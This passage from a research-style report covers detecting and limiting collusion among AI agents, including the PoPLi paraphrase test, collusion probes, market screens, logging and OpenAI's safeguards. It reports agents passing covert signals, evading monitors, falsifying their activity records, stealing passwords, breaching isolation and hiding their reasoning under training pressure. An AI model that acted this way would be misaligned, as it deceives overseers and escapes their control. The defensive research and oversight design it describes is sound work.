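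The first four rows suggest that coordination would be harder to start among agents with many different owners. OpenAI's agents did not have to persuade strangers with other interests, and no household paid when an agent spent hours on someone else's problem. A consumer would notice a large bill that their agent ran up on a stranger's behalf.

The last two rows suggest the opposite. OpenAI had the records and the authority to act, but still took weeks. Scattered owners would have less information, and none of them could shut down the others' agents. They would be closer to the wiki's administrator, who could delete pages but not stop the agents.

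One lesson from OpenAI's agents does carry over fairly well. They didn't need AgentDM or any other purpose-built service, because they turned ordinary infrastructure into a channel. Counting the users of encrypted messengers could therefore miss the coordination that matters most, so a low count is less reassuring than it seems.

The incidents don't show whether agents with different models, owners and interests would cooperate for long. Researchers could test this by giving such agents a shared place to write and tasks they cannot finish alone, having each owner pay for its own agent's time, and letting the agents run for months. Most tests of groups of agents last hours or days, which is too short to show whether a network retains useful information.

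## Detecting coordination without reading the messages

Nobody can read every channel that agents with many owners might use, but agents that coordinate also leave traces outside their messages. How encryption affects these traces depends heavily on where someone collects them.

| Where | Evidence | Who can collect it | What encryption removes | What encryption leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the endpoints | An agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning and internal activations | The agent's operator; for a rented model, only the AI company can record activations | Nothing, for the operator | Everything the operator's own agent handles |
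| On the network | Metadata | Relays, network providers, cloud hosts | The content of messages | Who contacts whom, when, and how much they send |
| In the world | Prices, bids, payments, simultaneous changes | Marketplaces, buyers, payment firms, regulators; for posted prices, anyone | Nothing | All of it |

### When the message looks innocent

An operator can read its own agent's messages and often its chain of thought, where OpenAI's agents discussed their cheating openly. But two agents can share a convention that gives an ordinary remark a second meaning. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) sketches a proof that a monitor that reads only the messages cannot beat chance if the disguise is good enough. In that case, the evidence has to come from what the recipient does.

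Suppose two brake suppliers' agents have a private understanding about how they phrase bland remarks about the market. If someone rewords one of these remarks but keeps its meaning, the agent receiving it may act differently because the signal is gone, while an outsider should act as before. Denamganaï turned this idea into a test in October 2026.

The test used the simulated auction that Agrawal and colleagues built, with three sellers and three buyers trading for ten hours, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. Each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. The test focused on two of the sellers. A script wrote the first seller's messages so that their wording varied independently of their meaning. In some markets, the second seller's private instructions explained how to read the wording.

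The test runs afterwards, on the logs. A fresh copy of the partner's model receives the full prompt that the partner received in a given hour. The copy writes two sets of five replies to the original message and a third set of five to a paraphrase written by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test then repeats these steps with an outsider in place of the partner. The outsider is another copy of the partner's model, with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.

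A program sorts each reply by what the seller does with its asking price: lower it, hold it, raise it or withdraw it. The distance between two sets of replies is

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|,

where *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the shares of replies in each set that choose action *a*. It is 0 if the two sets have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have none in common. Say the partner holds its price in all five replies to the original message, but lowers it in four of five replies to the paraphrase. The distance is 0.8. Some of this is noise, because a model's replies vary anyway, so the test subtracts the distance between the two sets of replies to the unchanged message. If that is 0.2, the partner scores 0.6. The final measure, called PoPLi, is the partner's score minus the outsider's.

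In the first experiment, PoPLi was 0.615 with the code and −0.027 without it. The whole gap came from the partner, since the outsider scored 0.000. To address the possible objection that the outsider did not know the partner's previous price, Denamganaï supplied it in a second version and extended the test to five kinds of market. Each figure below averages 40 replayed hours, and the last two rows come from the same ten markets. The right-hand columns show how often a monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged a market for collusion after reading the messages.

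| Market | PoPLi (95% interval) | Flagged from the speaker's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arranged collusion | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, openly stated intention | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus and code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
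| Code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated intention that conflicts | 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

PoPLi, unlike the monitor, separates the markets with a code from those without one. The table may understate the monitor's accuracy, though. In the markets with no arranged collusion, the unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors, so some of the nine flags may have been correct.

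Denamganaï set minimum standards for the test's components in advance. Replays of an unchanged prompt had to produce the partner's original action as the most common reply in at least 60 per cent of cases. They did so in 84 per cent of cases from the earlier markets and 92 per cent from the later ones. A judge model rated the paraphrases as keeping their meaning in all 80 earlier cases and 151 of 160 later ones. The paraphrases removed the feature that carried the code in 76 of the 80 earlier cases and all 160 later ones. In a trial run, the partner followed the code in 35 of 36 hours, but in only 25 of 44 hours when the speaker's plain words contradicted it.

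Two of the checks were weaker. The judge was the same model that wrote the paraphrases, and it recognised pairs with the same meaning 81 per cent of the time, just above the minimum of 80. There was also little evidence that the outsider responded to the speaker's messages, and an outsider that ignored every message would also score zero. When the speaker stated its intention openly, the outsider's measured response was 0.052, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.104. A second way of sorting the replies gave clearer evidence of a response, at 0.137.

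The test misses collusion through shared incentives. In the second row of the table, the two sellers had a bonus that depended on their combined profit, and their messages were neutral. There was no private signal for a paraphrase to remove, so PoPLi stayed near zero. The test also misses codes that depend on a message's meaning rather than its wording. Conventions stored in the model itself would escape it too, because the outsider would have the same conventions. Denamganaï did not test agents that expected the test and tried to defeat it.

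Normally only the partner's operator can run the test, because it requires the partner's complete prompts. In this experiment, the operator could have found the code by reading those prompts. The private instructions spelled it out, and the partner's notes mentioned it in all 40 sampled hours of the first experiment. The test would be more useful where an operator has too many logs to read, or where the convention developed gradually without being written down. Nobody has yet shown that the test works on a convention the agents developed themselves.

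### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these and use them to train a probe, a small program that learns which patterns accompany a given behaviour, such as lying. To detect collusion, they run the probe on each agent's activations and combine the scores.

A common measure of a collusion detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen colluding case above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had secretly agreed to steer the vote, and then tested them on a card game in which one agent signals the state of the deck to a partner through table talk. The best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on each of four open models. Claude Sonnet, given the game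 transcripts and examples of colluding committees, caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

AUROC is a poor guide to how a detector performs when false alarms must be rare. Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news coverage. When they allowed one false alarm per hundred honest cases, the best method caught only 38 per cent of the collusion.

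A more basic problem is that the probe might detect only the instruction to collude, since all the colluding agents had received it and none of the honest ones had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, checked this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Their committees of three to eight members, all running Qwen3-14B, discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted.

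A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman then trained their own probe with refusers among the honest examples, and it scored 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying they had declined, which the probe could also detect. When the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61, though part of the drop may have come from using a kind of input the probe wasn't trained on. With the instruction in place, the probe also flagged 59 per cent of the groups whose agents received it but never acted on it.

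They found two other ways a test can make a detector look better than it is. After the vote, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990, but it detected nothing beforehand. Comparing probes with monitors that read the public discussion can also mislead. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote, so even a perfect monitor would have had little evidence to use.

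Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents identical prompts and letting them choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices still scored 0.73 after they deleted the instruction. It caught 45 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and training it on more examples did not help.

They also trained a collusive goal into some agents instead of stating it in a prompt. Both probes ranked these agents well above honest ones, but the alarm thresholds set on the earlier data worked badly. The first probe flagged every colluding group, but also 21 per cent of one set of honest groups and 28 per cent of another. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but flagged only 14 per cent of the colluding groups. Operators would probably need to adjust the thresholds for each new setting, using groups they know to be honest.

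Collusion that nobody ordered is even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues had pairs of agents approve each other's work when a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. The researchers labelled 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The best of five detection methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. The agents openly mentioned colluding in their justifications or reflections in only two of the 229 rounds, and the researchers could not tell how many of the others were deliberate rather than poor judgement. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on episodes released with the earlier study that introduced this set-up. A simple word-counting program scored 0.89 on the same episodes because those agents discussed the collusion openly.

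A probe that detects instructions is still useful when, for example, an attacker has slipped an instruction into an agent's input without the operator noticing. But it needs the activations of every suspected agent. A company can record these if it runs open models on its own machines, but not if it rents a closed model. If rivals' agents run on models from different AI companies, no single company would have all the activations.

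Agents may also try to evade the probe. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, detection fell from 87 to 71 per cent when agents knew about the monitor, and to 55 per cent when colluders were also instructed to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. The tests did not include agents trained to evade the probe.

### On the network

Companies that relay messages can look for coordination without any access to the agents. Suppose one company's records cover 100 evenings, and two brake suppliers' agents exchanged messages on 20 of them. Both suppliers raised prices the morning after 15 of those 20 evenings, but after only 8 of the other 80. That is 75 per cent against 10 per cent, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

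Two suppliers' agents may exchange messages around the time both suppliers raise their prices without colluding. A jump in the price of steel, for example, could lead both suppliers to raise their prices and their agents to write to each other about a shared shipment. If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the relay that carries them cannot read them to check. Contact between two firms that have no business with each other would be more suspicious than contact between firms that regularly trade.

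Metadata is probably better at revealing that a channel exists than at showing its purpose. A server that normally only distributes software, like OpenAI's package server, should not receive thousands of small uploads from the agents that use it.

Each carrier also sees only its own part of the network. If agents use one relay on Monday and another on Tuesday, neither company has the full record. To make the comparison, the relay in the example would also need price data. A marketplace with its own messaging service would already have that data.

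### Prices, bids and payments

Agents that collude over an unreadable channel still have to act to benefit from colluding. They charge a price, submit a bid or move money, and encrypting their messages does not hide these actions from the buyer or the bank. Outcomes are also the main place to look for tacit collusion or collusion through shared incentives, which may involve no incriminating messages.

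Competition authorities already use statistical tests called screens to find suspicious outcomes. Screens work especially well on sealed-bid auctions, such as tenders for public works, because the buyer keeps the losing bids too. In a rigged tender, the firms choose the winner in advance and the others submit "cover bids", which they intend to lose. According to *Detecting Bid Rigging*, a guide by the consultancy Swiss Economics, cover bids tend to be close to one another and, because the firms build in a safety margin, well above the chosen winner's bid.

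Consider two invented tenders for resurfacing a road, with bids in millions of francs.

| | Bids | Spread of all bids | Gap ÷ spread of losing bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender A | 1.00, 1.03, 1.08, 1.13, 1.21 | 7.6% | 0.4 |
| Tender B | 1.10, 1.15, 1.16, 1.17, 1.18 | 2.7% | 3.9 |

The first marker is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. For tender B this is 0.031/1.152, or 2.7 per cent. The second marker is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. For tender B this is 0.05/0.013, or 3.9. The four losers in tender B bid almost the same amount and none came close to winning, whereas the second-lowest bidder in tender A did.

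A single tender like B proves little. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017), in *Screening for Bid-rigging*, applied screens of this kind to Swiss road-construction tenders without any prior information about collusion. Because a cartel might include only some of the firms and contracts, which would dilute its effect on overall averages, they combined several screens to pick out suspicious contracts and the firms that bid on them. They then tested whether those firms took turns winning, and isolated a group that looked like a local cartel. The Swiss competition authority opened an investigation based on these findings and sanctioned the firms in 2016.

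This result is impressive, but it does not give a false-alarm rate. The authority confirmed the suspicion about one group in one market, and calculating a rate would require knowing how often the same screens flag innocent firms. Screens can also miss a lot of collusion. Imhof (2017) tried two older statistical tests on a known cartel in which every firm took part and every contract was rigged (*Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*). The tests should have rejected the assumption of competition, but in many cases they did not.

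The low-spread marker would probably raise more false alarms among AI agents than among human bidders. It works because honest firms estimate their costs separately and get different figures, but five agents that run the same model on the same cost data may submit nearly identical bids without any contact. A large gap between the winning bid and the losing bids is harder to explain this way, since a shared model gives no obvious reason for one agent to bid far below the other four. However, that firm may have lower costs.

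Payments can show how a group divides its gains. If the firm that wins a tender then pays a losing bidder it has no other business with, the payment may be compensation for losing. A bank or payment company can see such transfers, but it usually doesn't see the bids. Simultaneous price changes are easier to observe but are weaker evidence of collusion, because a shared forecast can also cause them.

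Authorities mostly use screens to decide where to look. A 2022 OECD note discusses using them to support opening or closing a case, and as evidence for an infringement decision. A screen used as evidence must meet a much higher standard, because the firms will offer innocent explanations for the pattern it finds.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pairs of agents collude, and a test flags 90 per cent of colluding pairs and 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 9 colluding pairs and about 100 of the other 9,990, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

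Current tools would do worse. If Mohsin and Rahman's probe for free choices performed on pairs as it did on committees, it would catch 4 or 5 of the guilty pairs and flag 100 innocent ones, so about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. At a stricter setting they also report, which catches 24 per cent of attempts with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would give about two true alarms and ten false ones. That would raise the share of correct alarms to 19 per cent, but the probe would miss most of the collusion.

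The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. The 1,200 or so agents on OpenAI's second board form 1,200 × 1,199/2 = 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three. If all the agents were innocent, testing every pair with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would still flag about 7,200 pairs.

One way round this is to score each agent once and then look for a group that stands out. For any given group size, the most suspicious group on Mohsin and Rahman's measure is the agents with the highest scores, so a program can sort the agents and check one group of each size. This takes far less computing, and an operator can set one threshold for the whole population instead of one for each pair. But it works only if each colluding agent looks unusual on its own, which may not be the case when the only sign of collusion is that two ordinary-looking agents' behaviour is correlated.

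The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common collusion is. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board joined the attack on Hugging Face. If every pair among them counts as colluding, that is 244,650 pairs, about a third of the total. With the same test, which detects 90 per cent of colluding pairs and falsely flags 1 per cent of the others, about 98 per cent of alarms would then be correct. An operator whose agents all face the same impossible task has more reason to act on an alarm than a marketplace watching thousands of unrelated sellers.

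A second test can make up for a weak first one if their mistakes are unrelated. If an investigator applies such a test, with the same accuracy as the first, to the 109 flagged pairs, about 8 guilty pairs and 1 innocent pair remain flagged. If the two tests make the same mistakes, the second adds almost nothing. For example, two price screens could both flag the same honest sellers because those sellers buy forecasts from the same vendor.

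### Changing something and watching what follows

Intervening at randomly chosen times is a good second test, because a shared forecast that causes a false alarm in a price screen is unlikely to cause one here too. The simplest intervention is to remove the channel, and a gentler one is to delay messages. Suppose a supplier's agent usually raises its price about an hour after a rival's message arrives. A marketplace could hold messages for six hours on randomly chosen days. If the price rises on those days come about seven hours after the rival sends its message, the message probably triggers them. If they still come after one hour, the agent is responding to something else, perhaps the rival's public price. A delay may also make collusion harder to sustain, because the agents would take longer to detect cheating. But it also holds up honest messages, and a supplier may need to know within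 the hour that a lorry has broken down.

The partner-outsider test replaces one party in replayed logs, so it does not affect the live market. A live replacement could show longer-term effects, such as whether a group gradually recruits the newcomer, but it would affect real customers.

| | Remove the channel | Delay messages | Replace one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs all the agents | Easy | Easy | Easy, live or in replay |
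| Marketplace | Only on its own messaging service | Only on its own messaging service | It can add a test seller; a replay needs a seller's logs and model |
| Regulator | Usually needs a court order or a settlement | Usually needs a court order or a settlement | A replay needs logs and model access from the firms |

A developer can do all of this because it controls every agent. This fits Reid and colleagues' general point that an organisation can apply fewer controls as its agents deal with more outsiders. The developer can also alter a model's internal activations. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the pattern their probe relied on, colluders succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts instead of 41 per cent. Erasing a random pattern made no such difference. Adding the probe's pattern to agents that had refused did not make them collude, so the pattern seems to contribute to collusion but not to be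 enough to cause it.

A marketplace cannot rule out that its sellers have another channel. It also has a commercial reason to hesitate to delay messages, since sellers may leave for a marketplace that delivers them on time.

A regulator usually starts investigating late and runs none of the systems, but it can still use changes it didn't make. An outage at a messaging service removes a channel for a few hours, a seller going out of business removes a party, and a settlement such as RealPage's changes what data the software may use. The regulator can compare prices before and after each event, ideally against a similar market where nothing changed. However, these events are not random, and a settlement may change behaviour simply because the firms know they are being watched.

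AI agents may react to being watched too, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment. If a developer announces a test, the results may not show how its agents normally behave. Replaying old logs avoids part of this problem, because the agents acted before anyone chose which hours to examine.

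## Design choices and laws that limit coordination between agents

Agents have usually done some of the damage by the time an operator detects collusion, but developers and lawmakers can act earlier. They can limit which agents can communicate, tie each agent to an owner, keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and make collusion less rewarding. These measures rarely substitute for one another. Even a perfect record does not stop two agents from fixing a price, and if an agent gets around a strict limit on communication, the limit does not reveal who owns it.

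### Deciding who can talk

An isolated agent starts with no connections outside its own environment. A permissioned channel is an exception that the operator adds because a job needs it. The bicycle maker could let its purchasing agent contact the agents of four approved suppliers and nobody else. A gateway drops any outgoing message to an address that isn't on the approved list. The gateway has to be outside the agent's control, since the agent could otherwise add addresses to the list.

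The operator can also restrict what a message contains. Free text can hold almost anything, while a form with fields for the part, quantity, price and date can hold much less. But even a price field can carry a signal. If it accepts any amount from 20.00 to 26.00 euros in steps of one cent, it has 601 possible values, so one price can carry up to log₂ 601, or about 9.2, bits of information. Rounding to whole euros leaves seven values, or about 2.8 bits. The US Federal Communications Commission used the same idea when it made bidders in spectrum auctions choose from a list of permitted bids. Rounding does little against tacit collusion, because sellers can follow one another's prices just as well in whole euros.

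These restrictions make agents less useful. A supplier's agent that can only fill in a form cannot explain that a lorry has broken down. Somebody also has to update the list whenever the bicycle maker wants a quote from a new supplier.

Isolation tends to fail at the services that agents share, as it did at OpenAI's package server. An operator can give each agent its own copy of the service or make the shared copy read-only. Both options cost money and take staff time, and the operator first has to recognise that agents could use the service to pass messages.

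*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) applies the idea of isolation to whole markets. It describes "sandbox economies" in which agents trade with each other, classified partly by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. A tight boundary keeps a cartel or a crash among the agents from spreading to the human economy, but it also prevents agents from buying real goods, which creates commercial pressure to open it. Tomašev and co-authors expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default. They argue for designing markets deliberately, with auctions that allocate resources fairly and credentials that establish who an agent represents. They do not test whether agents in such a market would collude less.

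### Knowing whose agent it is

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that each running instance of an AI system have an identifier, with information attached about what it is and who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds "identity binding", which links an agent's actions to a person or company that the law already recognises.

This could work somewhat like a number plate. A registrar checks who the agent's owner is and issues a credential. The agent signs its requests with the credential, and websites can check the signature without knowing the owner's name. If the agent causes harm, the registrar can contact the owner or, with legal authority, reveal the owner's identity. Websites can also turn away agents that have no credential, which gives owners a reason to register.

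The administrator of the German wiki had nothing like this, so outside researchers later had to infer whose models the agents probably were.

Some partial forms of agent identification are in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a website can check that they come from that product, and A2A supports optional signed agent cards. Neither method shows which person the agent is acting for. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that need to be filled for their other controls to work. No published experiment seems to have tested whether identifiers make agents collude less.

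Identifiers would probably have only a modest effect. The two brake suppliers already know each other, so a cartel between them does not depend on anonymity. Identifiers would help more where one owner poses as many. On Moltbook, linking each account to a person would have shown how few people ran the accounts. But credentials can be stolen, as some of OpenAI's agents did with other people's passwords, and the identifier then points to the wrong person.

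A permanent identifier also lets websites track people. If an agent uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, those companies could combine their records about its owner. The registrar could instead issue a different identifier for each website and keep a list of which identifiers belong to the same agent. This would hide the link from the websites, but the registrar's list would be very sensitive.

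### Records that are hard to rewrite

After an incident, investigators need to know that nobody has edited the records. A tamper-evident log achieves this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Alongside each entry *m_i*, the log stores

*h_i* = H(*h_(i−1)*, *m_i*),

where *h_(i−1)* is the fingerprint stored with the previous entry. Changing an early entry changes its fingerprint, and so every later one. If the operator sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party each hour, it cannot later rewrite an older entry without the fingerprints failing to match. The outside party learns almost nothing about what the entries contain.

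The method shows that an entry has not changed since the program wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own activity records. Falsifying records is harder when the agent cannot reach the recording program. An investigator can also compare the logs at both ends of a conversation, because a message that appears in only one of them is suspicious. This comparison fails if both operators leave the message out.

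Keeping records also takes less work than reading them. Wijk and colleagues, for example, had to use a model for most of their analysis of the July message board.

A permanent log can also conflict with privacy law, since the European Union's GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. The operator can encrypt each entry with a separate key and compute the fingerprints from the encrypted text. Destroying a key then makes that entry unreadable without breaking the chain, but it also destroys evidence. If a company deletes keys after six months, an investigator who first suspects a cartel a year after the messages were logged would be unable to read them.

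### Readable messages or private ones

Advocates of oversight want agents' messages to be readable, while advocates of privacy want as few parties as possible to be able to read them. Both have a good case. The July board strongly supports the case for oversight, because investigators could reconstruct most of what happened from messages written in plain, if abbreviated, English.

One argument for encrypting agents' messages is that agents sometimes reveal private information, and any intermediary that keeps readable copies of the messages keeps that information too. Karthikeyan and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 leaked private information in more than 25 per cent of simulated cases. GPT-4 is an old model, but they argue that even a system with a perfect score could be vulnerable to an attack the benchmark left out.

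A central archive of readable messages could help firms collude. A relay that stored every supplier's quotes and discounts would hold the kind of confidential data that RealPage pooled to recommend rents, according to the states suing it. End-to-end encryption prevents the relay from reading that data and combining it across suppliers.

Three compromises try to preserve some oversight without giving the relay access to the messages.

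| Compromise | Who can read the messages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs held at the endpoints | Each operator, for its own agent | An operator may profit from the collusion or never look |
| Disclosure on lawful request | A court or regulator, after an order | Somebody must have kept the logs or the keys |
| Proof of compliance | Nobody outside; a checker learns only that a rule was met | The rule must be precise enough for a program to check |

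**Logs at the endpoints** are the most attractive option for companies because they require no change to the encryption. Operators can already read what their own agents send and receive. If the messages are signed, either company can later prove what the other's agent wrote, so an honest operator can expose a dishonest one. But if both companies like the deal their agents made, neither has a reason to report it.

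**Disclosure on lawful request** adds an outsider who can demand the records. If a court orders a fully end-to-end encrypted service to hand over messages, it will get only metadata and text that nobody at the service can decrypt. The order therefore has to go to an operator, or somebody else has to hold a spare key. The second level of *AgentCrypt*, a system built by Karthikeyan and colleagues, could provide such a key. It uses identity-based encryption, in which a role such as "HR manager" serves as the public key and a key manager derives the matching private key from a single master secret. The key manager could create a role for an auditor in the same way, and the auditor could then open anything encrypted for that role. However, anyone who holds the master secret, including a thief, can derive the private key for every role and read everything.

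**Proofs of compliance** protect content the most. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A supplier could commit in advance to a pricing program and a cost file that it cannot change later, then prove that its published price came from running the program on that file. A regulator could check the proof without seeing the costs.

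The proof would not show that the supplier's agent had received no messages from a rival, or that nobody chose the program because it keeps prices high. "Do not collude" is also much harder to express as a computable statement than "use this program and these inputs". Proving each step of a large language model's work takes far more computing than running the model, so for now such proofs suit small, fixed programs better than agents. For most companies, signed messages and endpoint logs, with disclosure under a court order, look like the best available balance.

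### Rules on paper and rules with penalties

An operator can also leave the channel open and try to discourage agents from colluding through it. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested two ways of doing this in a simulated Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to supply and the total supply determines the price. The experiment used six combinations of language models, some from different companies, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

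With no rule against collusion, 50 per cent of the runs ended in severe collusion. In the second condition, a written ban in every agent's prompt produced no reliable improvement. In the third, a program outside the agents enforced a public list of rules that set out what counted as evidence of coordination, what penalty followed and how an agent could return to good standing. The program recorded each decision in a log that it could add to but not edit. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs (5 of 90), and the average severity score fell from 3.1 to 1.8.

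The difference is large, but the third condition combined more precise rules, a program that monitored the agents and a penalty that took effect, so the result does not show which of these mattered most. The program also had data on the whole market, which a real overseer often lacks.

Written warnings can work. In Zeng and Rudzicz's tests, larger models accepted a secret tool much less often when the offer raised ethical concerns. But refusing an openly dubious offer is a single choice, while a seller in a repeated market has an incentive to seek higher profits in every round. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, sellers also lowered their prices when threatened with losing their licences, until a message from the chief executive pressed them to raise margins. An agent's incentives seem to need to match its instructions.

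The penalty has to be large when detection is rare. The sellers in the earlier example earn 10 per round when they collude and 5 when they compete. If an overseer catches colluders in 5 per cent of rounds and fines them *F*, collusion earns 10 − 0.05*F* on average, so the fine must exceed 100, or twenty rounds of honest profit, to deter it. If the overseer also wrongly fines honest sellers in 1 per cent of rounds, competing earns 5 − 0.01*F* and the fine must exceed 125. A fine that large takes a quarter of an honest seller's profit through mistakes, so better detection would make enforcement fairer as well as a stronger deterrent.

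A penalty in a simulation lowers the score the agent is trying to raise. A company pays a real fine, so the fine changes the agent's behaviour only if the company retrains, reinstructs or replaces the agent.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI runs all of its research agents, so it can use any of these tools without anyone else's agreement. Its 26 August account describes changes in four areas.

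OpenAI is moving untrusted code into more isolated environments and adding barriers between them and the internet. It designed the barriers so that a single compromised service should not give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. It also uses its own models to test the barriers.

The company now requires a second system to read the chain of thought of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluation that involves tools. For models in the class of Astra, Sol's more capable successor, the rule covers all internal work in which they use tools. The evaluations behind the July attack had no such monitor.

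The changes to training address willingness to collude most directly. OpenAI found that its agents readily adopted one another's goals. In one July exchange, an agent that had hesitated over an attack went ahead once another agent posted "GO". In response, the company is building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from anyone without authority over the task. Others teach agents to stay within their original task when they meet persuasive peers or find exposed passwords. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which should weaken the motive that brought many agents to the board.

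Such training could backfire if it penalises a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that strong training against bad intentions in the chain of thought taught a model to hide them while it continued to cheat. Hiding these intentions would weaken the monitoring that OpenAI now relies on heavily.

OpenAI has set clearer rules on who must respond to incidents and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In a later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, and that output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI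 tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises that account.

Agents on the July board sent an average of nearly 580 messages and files an hour, so about six would get through in 35 seconds and about 290 in half an hour. Either delay would be far shorter than the eleven days that passed in July, but a faster switch would not have helped in June, when staff chose not to stop the run.

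The new arrangements have been tested in practice at least once. On 20 September, according to EconoTimes, monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Isolation had failed again, though this time monitoring detected it. OpenAI does not claim that its closed environments are impossible to breach.

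### Who has checked

Outsiders have checked what happened in July much more closely than OpenAI's response. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its account of the break-in, and researchers from METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour. Neither review tested the new safeguards. OpenAI says that outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse, but a model that refuses a criminal's request may still leave notes for other agents during training. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published neither independent test results for Control Room nor figures on how often it has used the system.

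METR wants outside investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's May 2026 report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR asks that investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, developers would retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

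With the same access, an outside team could test OpenAI's new training fairly directly. It could give old and new models the same impossible tasks and a shared place to write, then count how many agents leave messages, follow a stranger's instructions or report that the task is broken. If fewer of the new agents left messages or followed strangers' instructions, and more reported broken tasks, that would be better evidence of the training's effect than a description of it. The team would also have to check that the new models were not just better at recognising a test.

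OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration. OpenAI also keeps a public list of incidents that affected outsiders, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and decides what to include in both the list and its safety documents.

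### When nobody runs all the agents

No one at OpenAI could halt a network whose agents belong to thousands of people. In Reid and colleagues' framework, as an organisation's agents deal with more outsiders, control depends less on the organisation itself and more on shared agreements, then on public infrastructure and collective action. The framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and it does not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, the case that worries people most about private agent networks.

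When the agents on a private network have many owners, controls have to be applied by companies that many of those owners depend on. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) makes this point and considers how providers of computing and online services could support identifiers, monitoring and activity logs when no single company deploys the agents.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
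|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | What its rented models read and write | Access to its models | Open models on an owner's computer |
| Cloud host | Which machines connect, when, and how much they send | Machines it hosts | Home computers and other hosts |
| Payment company | Who pays whom, and how much | Accounts and transfers | Favours, shared information and payments elsewhere |
| Identity registrar | Which owner is behind a credential | The credential | Services that accept agents without one |

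Model providers could see the most of what agents say to each other, and encryption between agents does not hide messages from them. Each message is readable at both ends, so monitoring one of the two agents is enough. If providers monitored 70 per cent of agents and agents paired up at random, at least one agent would be monitored in 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent, of conversations. The share would be much lower for agents whose owners want to collude, because they can run open models on their own computers, so the monitoring would mostly cover people with no reason to avoid it.

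Searching for collusion would also seriously intrude on privacy, because a provider would have to process the messages of agents that book medical appointments and negotiate salaries. Collusion is probably rare among consumers, so most of the owners the provider flagged would be innocent, and they could lose an assistant or a payment account over a mistake. Chan and co-authors themselves warn that visibility measures can threaten privacy and concentrate power.

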